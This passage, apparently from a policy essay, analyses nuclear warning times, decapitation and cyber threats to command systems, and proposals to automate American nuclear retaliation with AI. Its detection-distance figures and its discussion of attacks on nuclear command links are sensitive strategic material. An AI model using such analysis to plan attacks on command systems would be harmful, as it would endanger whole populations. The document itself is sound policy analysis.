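ground distance = R × arccos(R ÷ (R + h))

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, h is the object's altitude, and the angle is in radians. At 1,000 km altitude, R ÷ (R + h) is 0.864, the angle is 0.527, and the distance is about 3,400 km. At 40 km altitude the angle is only 0.112 and the distance about 700 km.

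| Object | Altitude | Distance at which a radar at the target could first detect it | Time left before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic warhead, high trajectory | 1,000 km | 3,400 km | about 12 minutes |
| Ballistic warhead, depressed trajectory | 300 km | 1,900 km | just under 5 minutes |
| Boost-glide vehicle | 40 km | 700 km | 2 to 3 minutes |
| Hypersonic cruise missile at Mach 5 to 6 | 20 km | 500 km | about 5 minutes |
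| Subsonic cruise missile | 50 metres | 25 km | under 2 minutes |

The altitudes are round numbers, and the times assume typical speeds. Acton's flight model, built partly to calculate how much tactical warning a glider attack would give, offers a check on the glider's row. With his lift-to-drag ratio of 2.6, a vehicle that starts at 6.1 km per second slows to about 4.5 km per second after gliding 4,300 km, and to about 4.1 after 5,000 km. It would cover those last 700 km in about 2 minutes and 40 seconds. A glider still flying at 6 km per second would take closer to two minutes.

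The early-warning radars of the 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning of ballistic missiles, rather than 12, because they stood well forward of the targets. A forward radar would also detect a glider earlier if the glider passed within several hundred kilometres of it, but the attacker knows where the radars are and can steer the glider around them.

Ballistic missiles can also cause much of this loss in warning time. Flying one on a depressed trajectory cuts the 12 minutes to less than five, and a glider cuts another two or three.

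### Acting on one kind of sensor

Dual phenomenology works only if the radar report arrives while there is still time to act on it. A glider from western Russia would reach its target in about 25 minutes. The order and the launch would take seven of those, so a president willing to act on satellite data alone would have about 18 minutes for detection, assessment, convening and the decision, compared with 23 for an ordinary ballistic missile. A president who insisted on radar confirmation from near the target would get it two or three minutes before impact, at least four minutes too late to launch.

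Automation would do little about this, because the missiles would still need time to clear their bases even if a machine replaced the crews. A machine that waited for both kinds of sensor to detect an attack would probably launch too late. One that did not wait would start a nuclear war on infrared evidence alone, while a person with 18 minutes can at least look for other evidence.

A glider that stays hot leaves a moving track, which SBIRS could follow for ten minutes or more. This does not satisfy dual phenomenology, which requires confirmation from a second type of sensor, but a sustained track is harder to misidentify than a brief flash. An attack large enough to destroy hundreds of silos would probably also include many ballistic missiles, which radar would detect at the usual distance. The loss of radar confirmation matters most in a small attack on a few important sites, where every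 incoming weapon might be a glider.

Gliders also make it harder to tell what an attack is aimed at. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States would probably detect the launch of the booster but could not predict the glider's path. An officer could report that something was coming but not whether it was heading for Washington, a missile field or a conventional air base. This is a problem for pre-selected responses, because the type of attack would remain a guess until late in the flight.

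A state without good infrared satellites is in a much worse position. The United States and Russia have had warning satellites since the 1970s, and China was reportedly building its own with Russian help when Tracy and Wright published their first paper. For a government that relies on ground radar, radar is the only source of warning, so a glider would cut its total warning from about twelve minutes to two or three. That is too short for any of the procedures described so far. So little radar data would also be a very poor basis for letting a machine launch before impact.

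### Cruise missiles and short distances

A hypersonic cruise missile is powered for much of its flight by a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air passing through it at supersonic speed. The engine's thrust falls as the missile goes faster, and with the jet fuels that military designs use, it stops producing useful thrust at about Mach 7 or 8. Wright and Tracy (2024) therefore find in *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles* that these missiles take longer than gliders to cover the same distance.

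Hypersonic missiles threaten warning time because their launchers can get close to the target. An American programme manager expected a missile of this type to reach targets 900 to 1,100 km away in 10 to 12 minutes. Russia's Zircon, which ships and submarines can carry, reportedly flies about 400 km at Mach 5 to 6, which takes around four minutes. The six-minute flight that Lowther and McGiffin attribute to such weapons implies a launch point some 550 to 750 km from the target. An ordinary ballistic missile takes five to six minutes to fly 400 km, so a navy that can bring a launcher that close removes most of the defender's time whichever missile it fires.

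Satellites may have more trouble detecting these missiles than intercontinental ones. The rocket that boosted the X-51A, the American test vehicle on which Wright and Tracy based their model, burned for less than half a minute and gave a much smaller signal than a three-stage booster does. However, American satellites routinely detected Iraqi Scud launches in 1991.

Stealthy cruise missiles fly below the speed of sound and may take hours to arrive, but they can reduce warning time by escaping detection. Their small jet engines produce no bright plume for a satellite to detect, and a missile 50 metres above the ground stays below a radar's horizon until it is about 25 km away. Hills shorten that distance, as does a shape that reflects little of the radar beam. Aircraft carrying radars can extend the view by looking down, if they are in the right place. Otherwise, the first reliable sign of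 attack may be a nuclear explosion.

No launch-on-warning system, human or automatic, can respond to an attack that produces no warning. An automated system could respond to such an attack only after explosions, at level 4 of the scale of delegation. Survivable weapons and a surviving chain of command would allow retaliation without automation.

### Weapons in service

Russia and China have put several of these weapons into service. Wright and Tracy reported in February 2023 that Russia had deployed Avangard, an intercontinental glider with a nuclear warhead, on its SS-19 missiles. Avangard is said to reach Mach 20 or more, but its capabilities are not public. China declared the DF-17, which carries a glider about 1,200 km at Mach 5 to 10, operational in October 2019. Russia also has Kinzhal, which officials and journalists often call hypersonic but which is better described as an air-launched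 ballistic missile. It manoeuvres with fins as it descends and has a range of up to about 1,500 km. By the end of 2024 Russia had also fielded Zircon, which it may have first used early that year.

American programmes were further behind. After problems with the HTV-2, the Pentagon turned in the mid-2010s to gliders with ranges of a few thousand kilometres, mainly for evading or destroying an opponent's defences in a regional war. *Hypersonic Weapons* (Sayler, 2024) described American glide and cruise missiles as still in development. The main cruise missile project has an estimated range of about 500 km.

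Of the Russian and Chinese weapons, only Avangard has the range to threaten the continental United States from Russian or Chinese territory, and Russia already had ballistic missiles that could arrive sooner. The others mainly affect neighbouring countries and forces within about 1,500 km of a launcher, which an ordinary ballistic missile can already reach in about ten minutes or less.

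## Attacks on leaders and command systems

Even with plenty of time to decide, a government that rides out an attack cannot strike back if its leaders are dead or unable to reach their forces. This risk has little to do with missile speed. An attacker could plant malicious software months before a crisis, and a war that began with conventional weapons could destroy the communication links needed to send a nuclear order.

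### Killing the people who give the order

A decapitation strike on a country's leaders works only if nobody else can order retaliation. Officers in the capital would know about the explosions, but a submarine crew that stopped receiving messages could not tell at first whether the president was dead or a transmitter had broken.

The obvious precaution is predelegation, level 2 on the scale of delegation, which lets surviving officers launch. A ruler who fears a coup may not want his officers to hold that power, so he has more reason than other leaders to consider level 4, a machine that launches after it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with him.

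The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the closest recent test of a decapitation attack, although Iran had no nuclear weapons. According to AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026), a strike on a meeting of senior officials killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the first hour. Later strikes killed much of the political and military elite. Bennett (2026), in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, reports that on the first day the United States attacked roughly 1,000 targets and Israel flew roughly 700 fighter sorties, and calls the attackers' intelligence on the leaders' whereabouts unprecedented.

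Iran retaliated the same day. Alex Plitsas, a former Pentagon official quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Iran’s supreme leader is dead. Here’s what it means*, inferred that either Khamenei's designated successor or senior officers had directed the response, and thought they had tried to keep it proportionate. Khamenei's son Mojtaba took over, and Iran kept fighting until the two sides reached a deal in June.

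Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the country's most powerful military force, had prepared for the attack by delegating authority far down the ranks, according to Reuters' *Iran's Revolutionary Guards take wartime lead, ensuring harder line, sources say*. A deputy defence minister said that every commander had named successors extending three ranks down. An analyst told Reuters that the Guards had developed this doctrine after watching Iraq's army collapse in 2003. Business Today's *31 autonomous war units* (2026) describes a plan under which 31 regional commands could fire missiles and drones without central approval. This predelegation of authority to use conventional weapons kept retaliation going without any automated launch. Reuters also pointed out the risk that mid-ranking officers with the power to attack neighbouring states might miscalculate or widen the war.

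Andrei Lankov, a historian of Korea quoted in Financial Express' *What is North Korea's new Constitution amendment on 'automatic' nuclear response*, called Iran a "wake-up call" for North Korea and thought that killing a country's leaders at the start of a war would probably be decisive. But Bennett points out that Iran's government survived, and doubts that the United States will ever have such good intelligence on Pyongyang.

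Pape (2026) argues in *Killing an enemy leader often escalates conflict and chaos* that assassination passes authority to successors who must prove their resolve. His main precedent is Dzhokhar Dudayev, the Chechen separatist leader. Russian missiles killed Dudayev in 1996 by homing in on his satellite phone during a call, and command shifted to men less interested in negotiating. The episode also shows that a leader in hiding may reveal his position by using the link he needs to give orders.

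Lankov and Bennett are partly answering different questions. A ruler may reasonably fear for his life even if his death would not bring down the state. Deterrence depends on whether somebody can order retaliation soon after the leader dies, and in Iran somebody could. However, the war does not prove that a nuclear decapitation strike would fail. Nuclear weapons could kill many successors at once, and a local commander with permission to launch a nuclear missile may still need codes held elsewhere. Even Iran's conventional command took months to recover. Sharifi reports in *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War* that Mojtaba Khamenei was still filling gaps in August, when he made six military appointments in 48 hours.

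### Cyber intrusion

Hackers could stop a launch order without killing any leaders or damaging any missiles. They might block the message, corrupt the codes that prove it is genuine, or disable software that the missiles need. The victim might not discover the attack until the order failed.

In *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats*, Futter (2016) thinks governments will probably never be able to tell whether an intruder has compromised their nuclear systems. In the 1990s the United States discovered a back door into a naval broadcast system that carried launch orders. In October 2010, launch officers in Wyoming lost control of 50 Minuteman missiles. Blair thought it at least possible that an outsider could have exploited the breakdown to cause a launch.

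An intrusion gives a government a reason to make its weapons less dependent on the network. The government could let local commanders launch if the network failed (level 2), or have a machine near the missiles do so (level 4). Either change would favour "always" over "never", a priority that Futter already sees in Russia, the United States and, to a lesser extent, China.

Such intrusions are hard. Lindsay explains that almost every operation needs software custom-built for its target and a great deal of intelligence work. The United States also keeps its nuclear systems off unsecured networks where it can. One head of Strategic Command suggested that the age of the American command system might protect it from the latest hacking techniques, an advantage that modernisation would remove.

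An attacker cannot reveal a successful intrusion to make a threat, because the victim would then repair the flaw. Lindsay calls this the "cyber commitment problem". The victim could enter a crisis confident in its deterrent while the attacker was equally confident that the deterrent would not work, so each side would expect the other to back down.

### Left of launch

The United States has openly considered attacking missiles before they take off. Planners call this "left of launch" because events before the launch are to its left on a timeline. The methods include hacking, electronic interference and sabotage, and some writers also include air strikes.

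The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the first public use of the term to a 2014 memo between the chiefs of the Army and Navy, who wanted a cheaper and more sustainable approach to missile defence. In 2016, Pentagon official Brian McKeon told Congress that such methods would reduce the burden on interceptors, which shoot down missiles in flight.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether left-of-launch operations have worked, because new missiles often fail anyway. The New Republic states as fact that they degraded North Korean missile tests during the Obama years, while Lindsay writes only that the United States may have manipulated data inside North Korea's missile systems. An older precedent is Canopy Wing, a Cold War programme that combined electronic warfare and information operations against Soviet command. Warsaw Pact officials learned of it through espionage,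 and one account says it sent "ice-cold shivers" down their spines.

Futter objects to treating left-of-launch operations as simply another kind of missile defence. Interceptors are used after an enemy has fired, but a cyberattack would probably have to come before, and would depend on having already entered the enemy's network. Russia and China can count interceptors and estimate how many warheads would get past them, but they cannot count hidden intrusions, so American assurances that the methods are meant for North Korea are difficult to verify.

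Attacking before launch also requires predicting that a launch is coming. The New Republic reports that Rhombus, an American company that sells AI forecasting to the military, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. That rate is weak evidence of how well the software would predict a nuclear launch, which is far rarer than most events. But an error rate of one in five would be disastrous if a government used such predictions to decide when to attack nuclear forces.

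Left-of-launch methods threaten both the targeted state's weapons and the system that controls them. This gives the state reasons to keep its missiles on high alert and to move launch authority away from a vulnerable centre.

### A wargame with hacked nuclear forces

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied how people respond to these threats. Between 2018 and 2020, they ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. About 71 percent of the players were American, and more than half were senior professionals, though only 16 percent described themselves as nuclear experts.

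Each team of four to six played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country, "Our State", in a dispute with an equally powerful neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region, sent in security forces and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Teams wrote a response plan for each crisis, and players then answered a survey. The teams faced no live opponent and did not learn how their plans would have turned out.

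Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned teams to have a cyber exploit, a vulnerability, both, or neither. The exploit was a way into the enemy's NC3 that would probably stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. The vulnerability gave the enemy the same kind of access to the team's own NC3.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Cyberattack on enemy NC3, second crisis | Nuclear attack, second crisis |
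|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | just over 30%, both groups without an exploit combined | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | see row above | 0% |

The wargame did not support the idea that fear of being hacked makes a country strike first. No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, every team that used them had an exploit, and no team cited its own vulnerability in its plan as a reason for nuclear use. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60 percent in the first crisis and 48 percent in the second said it had made them more restrained about using nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

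The exploit had the opposite effect. Players trusted it, although its description was as uncertain as the vulnerability's. Many teams combined it with plans to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces by other means. Just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans for the second crisis anyway. Only about eight teams launched nuclear attacks, so the gap between 11 and 21 percent could easily be chance. The contrast between teams with and without an exploit is more convincing.

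The evidence on predelegation and automation is weaker. Schneider and colleagues report that "many teams" turned to predelegation, or even to automation, to protect themselves against the vulnerability, but they do not say how many. The response form listed sixteen actions, including nuclear alert and nuclear attack, but not predelegation or automation. The finding comes from what teams wrote in their own words, so it cannot show how much more often vulnerable teams chose these measures.

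In the written plans, one team wanted to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its forces as a warning against a first strike. Another planned to protect its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) by moving it to "an autonomous level". A third gave lower commanders authority to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, so a cyberattack alone could have led to nuclear war.

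The wargame shows that some people, when told that their command system is open to attack, will consider giving up control over launch. It does not measure whether giving up control causes accidents, and Schneider and colleagues rely on earlier research for that claim. They deliberately made the cyber threat extreme, and acknowledge that a single exploit could hardly disable a whole arsenal unless the command system was highly centralised and had few backups.

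### Attacks on satellites

A government that lost its warning satellites would have less time to respond to an attack and less evidence that one was under way. If it lost its communications satellites instead, it might know exactly what was happening but struggle to send an order.

Operators would quickly notice if a satellite stopped transmitting, but they would need longer to establish whether the cause was a fault, jamming, a cyberattack or a weapon. The satellites that states have destroyed in tests were below 1,000 km, while many warning and communications satellites orbit at about 36,000 km. A rocket taking the most efficient path to that height needs around five hours, which would give the satellite's owner some notice. Jamming, a laser or a satellite already nearby could act much faster.

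Losing communications satellites would make predelegation more attractive, and perhaps also a level 4 system that could act without them. Losing warning satellites might tempt leaders to choose in advance how to respond if the sensors stopped sending data, a level 3 arrangement. But losing warning satellites would be a poor reason to adopt level 5, automated launch on warning, because the attack would have removed the data that the machine depends on. If engineers programmed the machine to treat missing data as a sign of attack, a technical failure could bring it closer to launching.

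### Conventional strikes on shared systems

When the same satellites, radars or links serve both conventional and nuclear operations, an enemy might damage a nuclear command system without meaning to start a nuclear war. This shared use is called entanglement.

The satellites that would warn Washington of a nuclear attack also detect shorter-range missiles with conventional warheads. An enemy firing such missiles at American bases might want to blind the satellites to give the defenders less warning. Washington could mistake the loss of those satellites for preparation for a nuclear strike. Futter describes a similar risk in China, where nuclear and conventional forces reportedly share parts of their command system. A cyberattack on the conventional side could look like an attack on the nuclear side.

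The government would soon know that it had lost a radar or a command post, but it could not tell from the damage why the enemy had attacked. As a conventional war continued and more links failed, leaders might predelegate launch authority while they could still reach their commanders. A level 4 system would be especially dangerous in such a war because conventional strikes could cut its contact with the leadership, leaving the detection of nuclear explosions as the only check.

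Governments can try to deter such strikes. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the first Trump administration said it might consider a nuclear response to a significant non-nuclear attack on American warning or command systems. This policy gives an enemy a reason not to attack those systems, but it also makes misreading the purpose of a conventional strike more dangerous.

### Why a large arsenal is hard to cut off

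To prevent American retaliation, an attacker would have to block every usable route from every lawful successor to the surviving weapons. The law names eighteen successors to the president, starting with the vice president. An attacker that destroyed the fixed command centres would still have to deal with the submarines and airborne command posts. These backups are imperfect, but no attacker could be confident of defeating them all.

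Backups make it harder for an attacker to block an order. Suppose there are five independent ways to send the order and the attacker has an 80 percent chance of blocking each one. The chance of blocking all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the order would still have about a two-in-three chance of getting through.

The calculation fails if the routes share a weakness. If all five used the same faulty software, one intrusion might disable them all, and the attacker's chance of success could rise back to 80 percent. Lindsay therefore recommends using different kinds of equipment as well as more of it, although this costs more and makes the system harder to integrate.

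An automated launcher would add its own sensors, software and transmitters to the command system. Lindsay notes that hackers might disconnect the sensors a doomsday machine uses to detect an attack, disable its launch commands, or set it off by mistake. False data could also mislead it. The launcher would share the weaknesses of any links it had in common with the rest of the system. Separate links would give the state another way to retaliate, but an additional crewed aircraft would do the same.

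The case for automation is stronger in a state with few weapons, no dependable submarines and one ruler who does not trust his subordinates. North Korea, which has written automatic retaliation into law, comes much closer to that description than the United States does.

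## The proposal for an automated American response

The best-known proposal for automating nuclear retaliation is American. In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin wrote that the United States might need a system based on artificial intelligence that could detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and order the launch. They acknowledged that readers would likely compare it to *Dr. Strangelove* and to Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

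Lowther and McGiffin call the shrinking time for a decision "attack-time compression". In the 1950s Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Missiles reduced that to minutes, yet American officials stayed confident that the president could act in time. Lowther and McGiffin think officials can no longer be sure of that, because Russia has concentrated on weapons that are hard to detect. One of their examples is a Russian launcher that looks like a shipping container. Its makers claim it can fire cruise missiles from a cargo ship, a train or a truck. Weapons that arrived unnoticed could wreck parts of the command system before anyone had ordered a response.

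Lowther and McGiffin argue that deterrence depends on what an enemy believes, and that an enemy that expected to paralyse the president might risk a first strike. When they returned to the subject in War on the Rocks in 2024, they put more weight on coercion, arguing that Russia or China could use its advantage to make Washington back down in a dispute. By then China was rapidly enlarging its arsenal and Russia had made repeated nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine, while the United States had not added any weapons.

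### Four ways out

In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin weighed four responses to the problem. One was to build forces and command links that could absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate. New land-based missiles would travel by road and rail instead of going into the old silos, a radical change to a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. Lowther and McGiffin's main objection was that the country would have to accept a great many deaths, and perhaps the loss of its leaders, before it responded. But launching sooner would not save the people under the first wave, because those missiles would already be on their way. It might save the American silo missiles and destroy some weapons the enemy had held back.

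Another option was preemption, in which the United States would invest in intelligence on enemy preparations and the president could strike first if an attack seemed imminent. Lowther and McGiffin called this antithetical to American values but possibly better than the destruction of American society. Striking before the enemy launched any missiles would solve the time problem, but it would require the president to act on a forecast of what the enemy was about to do.

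Lowther and McGiffin wrote that the United States could also impose the same danger on its adversaries by placing nuclear missiles near their borders and coasts. Moscow and Beijing would then have as little time to respond as Washington, and might agree to limit such weapons. They cited as a precedent the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. They conceded that if one country refused, such as China, the plan would become a race for first-strike weapons.

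Their claims for the remaining option, a system based on AI, were surprisingly modest. AlphaGo Zero, which they cited as the world champion at the board game Go, learned by playing the game repeatedly, and nobody can practise nuclear war that way. They therefore thought a narrow system was more realistic than one that learned for itself. It could help people detect an attack and find the planned response that best fitted it, which might relieve the time pressure "to a small degree". They added that AI's failures were numerous, and that whether the country chose AI, one of the other options or something else was "not our primary concern".

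Their critics mostly passed over that sentence. In *Strangelove redux*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Field (2019) reported that two experts were proposing to give AI control of the launch button. He listed their alternatives but thought they clearly favoured AI, an understandable reading given the title *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. Five years later, the two experts had dropped the reservation and concluded that the country needed a dead hand "more than ever".

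### Manual and automatic

In the system the 2024 article describes, the new president would meet with advisers in peacetime, soon after an election, and choose a preferred response to each of a range of possible first strikes on the United States. Staff would enter these choices into the system, which could then run in either of two modes.

In manual mode, software would only speed up the warning data and suggest whichever of these responses most closely fits the attack. If the president treats the suggestion as one piece of advice, this is level 1 on the scale of delegation. If he simply confirms it, this is level 3, except that a machine has matched the attack to a description.

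In automatic mode, which is level 5, the system would detect the incoming weapons, match the attack to the closest pre-selected response and authorise its execution. No person would act between the detection and the order, which could come before any warheads landed. Lowther and McGiffin imagine the president switching to automatic during a nuclear crisis and telling the adversary, in the hope of deterring an attack. If the adversary attacked anyway, the response would be quick.

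"Dead hand" is a misleading name for the proposed American system because it could launch while the president was alive, well and able to communicate. Lowther and McGiffin describe Perimeter as a provision for Soviet leaders who feared losing the ability to command. They stressed the difference in 2019, when they wrote that their system would be far more than a "dead man" switch because it would choose the response from its own assessment of the attack.

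By 2024 they said that much the same arrangement would give AI no authority to decide. They borrowed its structure from the Rational Behavior Model, which the Naval Postgraduate School developed for autonomous ships. In that model, AI helps interpret the sensors, while plans written beforehand by people govern what the ship does. The distinction is reasonable up to a point, since the president would have decided in advance how to answer a certain kind of attack. But in automatic mode the software would decide whether such an attack was taking place, and a mistake could start a nuclear war through a fully authorised order.

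*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, claims there has been "no serious proposal" to entrust a computer with the decision to launch. This is true only if a choice the president made in peacetime counts as the decision to launch, or if Lowther and McGiffin's proposal does not count as serious.

### Whether the threat is new

O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, replied in *Whither Skynet?* within a month. He thought the two men had misread the threat their solution was meant to address. Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, can attack ports and coastal cities, but it cannot reach Strategic Command in Nebraska and would struggle to get near Washington. It could destroy a submarine base, but not the submarines already at sea. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast could threaten the capital,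 but they could also do so during the Cold War, when the Soviet Union might have used dozens of attack submarines to launch them. The United States responded then by dispersing its leaders among fixed and mobile command posts.

O'Brien also thought that Russia had built these weapons mainly to get past American missile defences, as Vladimir Putin had said. Putin's statement is evidence about motive, but a weapon built to evade interceptors can still be used in a surprise attack. O'Brien also claimed that gliders give more warning than an ordinary intercontinental missile, but a glider on the same rocket would probably arrive about five minutes sooner than a missile on the usual high trajectory.

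He proposed more mobile command posts, backup infrastructure, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, which would give the president extra hours in the air to decide. These remedies are cheap compared with a new command system. He also suggested sending missile submarines to sea with a "letter of last resort". British prime ministers write such letters to tell submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. The letter is a kind of advance decision, close to level 2 or 3 on the scale, but an officer must be satisfied that the country has been destroyed before he opens it, and he has days to make that judgment.

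These measures would let a president, a successor or a submarine commander retaliate after the silos were destroyed, but they would not save the missiles inside. They therefore resolve the problem Lowther and McGiffin raise only if the remaining forces are enough, as O'Brien evidently thinks they are.

### What the software would know

O'Brien does not oppose automation in general, and writes that software that quickly connected intelligence reports would be invaluable in a crisis. He gives the example of the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship that American intelligence photographed in 1962 as it loaded at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and again as it unloaded in Cuba. CIA analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963. In the meantime, American commanders had planned to bomb and invade the island without knowing that the warheads were probably there.

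O'Brien objects to letting software act on the result. Go players can see every piece on the board, but in a nuclear crisis an adversary has every reason to feed false data to American sensors beforehand and to attack the sensors and communication links once fighting starts. A person might cope badly with missing and contradictory reports, but O'Brien sees no sign that a computer would cope better. He also asks how a system tolerant enough to ignore such disturbances would improve on the people it replaced. It would wait when the evidence was poor, losing the speed it was built to provide, while a less tolerant system might launch in response to a disturbance.

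Lowther and McGiffin would partly address the risk of error by requiring several differently designed algorithms to agree before a result goes forward without human review. They compare this to the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which every layer of protection has holes but a disaster happens only when the holes line up.

Some invented numbers show how much this rule could achieve. Suppose there are three algorithms, and each mistakes a harmless but suspicious event for an attack one time in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three make the same mistake is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now suppose there is also a fault that misleads all three at once, and that it occurs in 0.1 percent of such events. Then

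chance of a false agreement = c + (1 − c) × p³

where c is the chance of the shared fault and p is each algorithm's own error rate. With c = 0.001 and p = 0.01, the result is 0.001001, or about one in a thousand. A rare shared fault has made the system a thousand times more dangerous than the simple multiplication suggested. A fourth algorithm would hardly help. It would cut the independent part to one in a hundred million and leave the total at one in a thousand.

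The result therefore depends on c, which nobody can measure for an attack that has never happened. Different designs should reduce the risk that one programming error affects all the algorithms. But in Lowther and McGiffin's example the algorithms all examine data from the same infrared satellites, so an error in that data could affect all of them. The algorithms may also have been trained on the same data. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military innovation, told Field that an early-warning algorithm would have to rely entirely on simulated attacks. Lowther and McGiffin point out that existing sensors collect abundant training data, but if the designers of a simulation were wrong about how an enemy would attack, three algorithms trained on it would share their error.

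In November 1979, someone caused a false alarm by loading a training tape into a live warning computer. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the exercise for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains everything the sensors would report in one. That holds only if the AI receives the tape's data, since software reading the signal directly from a satellite would have found nothing unusual. Any number of algorithms receiving the tape's data would have agreed with one another because they shared the same faulty input.

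Lowther and McGiffin do not propose to abandon dual phenomenology, and radar confirmation would remove many shared faults. But radar may confirm an attack by gliders or a nearby submarine's missiles too late for a launch on warning, and these are among the threats that make them want a faster system.

The agreement rule also makes the system less likely to respond automatically to a real attack. If each algorithm independently misses one real attack in a hundred, the chance that at least one of the three misses it is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent, and the system then has to wait for a person. An enemy could cause the same delay by confusing one algorithm. The rule thus favours "never" over "always". That is surely the right preference for a machine that can start a nuclear war, but the system would be most likely to need a human decision when the attack was confusing and sensors were damaged,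 which is when people would have the least time to make one.

### Choosing a response months ahead

Lowther and McGiffin make a stronger case when they criticise how presidents currently prepare. The military regularly rehearses nuclear command, but Lowther and McGiffin write that the president takes no part in these exercises. A president could face the decision for the first time during a real attack, while being rushed to a bunker or an aircraft. A president who had already thought through the options calmly would probably choose better.

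It is harder to believe that the president could choose a response to every possible attack. Suppose planners distinguish four possible attackers, three sizes of attack, five kinds of target, and three situations (peace, a conventional war, or a nuclear exchange that has already begun). At ten minutes for each of the 180 cases, the president would need 30 hours, and the descriptions of the attacks would still be crude. These numbers are invented too, but adding one more distinction with two possible answers would double both the cases and the hours.

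Sensor data would not show some distinctions. One missile from a Russian submarine might be an accident, the act of a rogue crew, a demonstration, or the start of an attack on the leadership. Its track could look the same in each case, but a sensible president would respond to each very differently, and might first want to hear from Moscow on the hotline. The system is supposed to find the "closest" pre-selected response, but somebody has to define closeness, and an attack can resemble a planned case in size and direction while differing in the one respect that matters. The designers could add a rule that sends any unfamiliar attack to a person, but an intelligent enemy would then make sure its attack was unfamiliar.

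A president's preferences also change. A president who chose a large response in January might be close to a ceasefire in October, and would have to remember to revise the settings. Lowther and McGiffin admit that a president might refuse to choose in advance, and say nobody can know until someone tries. They correctly point out that even a reluctant president would gain from taking part in exercises, but this supports the exercises and the manual mode, not letting the machine proceed without him.

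Ford (2026), a former American arms control official, makes the better case for the manual mode in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*. He asks whether AI advice would be better than what the president has now, a limited menu of prepared plans and almost no chance of changing one within a few minutes. If the president wanted to spare certain targets and add others, software might work out the military effects and civilian deaths in time for him to decide. Ford thinks this could leave more room for moral judgement than the present system does.

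An automated response could also leave less room for human judgment. Field describes a study of pilots who said they would not trust an automated report of an engine fire without other evidence. In a simulator, they acted on the report alone, then told the researchers that there had been other evidence. A president who sees his own earlier choice on the screen, next to a machine's high-confidence assessment, has even more reason to go along with the machine.

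Ford considers fully autonomous launch unlikely, with one exception. If an all-out nuclear war had already begun, he sees some logic in letting AI find and attack the enemy's remaining nuclear weapons as fast as possible. He compares this to the guns that warships set to automatic when several missiles are coming at them. But a gun that fires at the wrong moment wastes ammunition or, at worst, hits an aircraft, which is far less harm than a mistaken nuclear strike would do. Somebody would also first have to conclude that the war could no longer be limited or stopped. That requires judging what other leaders are thinking, which Ford expects machines to do badly.

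### How much deterrence automation would add

If the automatic mode worked perfectly, it would still be worth having only if it deterred attacks that the United States could not deter already. A simple model of deterrence compares what an attacker expects to lose with what it expects to gain. The attacker holds back when

p × C > G

where p is the probability of retaliation as the attacker estimates it, C is the damage retaliation would do, and G is the expected gain from attacking. Equivalently, p has to exceed G ÷ C.

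For illustration, let the gain be 30 and the damage 100, so that the attacker holds back if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 30 percent. Suppose also that an automated launcher would succeed 80 percent of the time when every other means of retaliation had failed. The launcher then makes very different contributions to two kinds of state:

| State | p without automation | p with automation | Expected loss to the attacker | Is the attacker deterred? |
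|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines likely to survive and receive orders | 90% | 98% | 90, rising to 98 | Yes, in both cases |
| Forces and leaders easy to destroy | 20% | 84% | 20, rising to 84 | Only with automation |

*All figures are illustrative.*

The United States is much closer to the first row. Horowitz made the same point to Field, saying that a state with a secure second strike can absorb changes in the speed of attack because it can always retaliate. In 2025 Richard Correll, then the nominee to lead Strategic Command, told senators in *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* that American forces and their command links together ensure that no adversary ever believes it could eliminate the country's ability to respond. He also called the command system "assured, reliable, resilient, and credible". An admiral in his position would be unlikely to say anything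 else, since expressing confidence is part of deterrence. Still, public American assessments that put p near the second row are hard to find.

Lowther and McGiffin could reply that p is the attacker's estimate of the probability of retaliation, and that planners in Moscow or Beijing may be more optimistic than Correll about paralysing an American president. That is possible, but visibly protecting the president's links to the submarines would also raise that estimate, without requiring a machine that can launch on its own.

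A more serious problem for the simple model is that G may be very large in a crisis. A government that believes it is about to suffer a nuclear attack can "gain" by striking first, even if it expects terrible retaliation, because it would suffer terrible damage anyway. If G were 95 in the example, raising p from 90 to 98 percent would deter an attack that would otherwise go ahead. This is the strongest argument for automation in a country with good submarines, but it applies in a crisis, when both sides are frightened and false alarms are especially dangerous.

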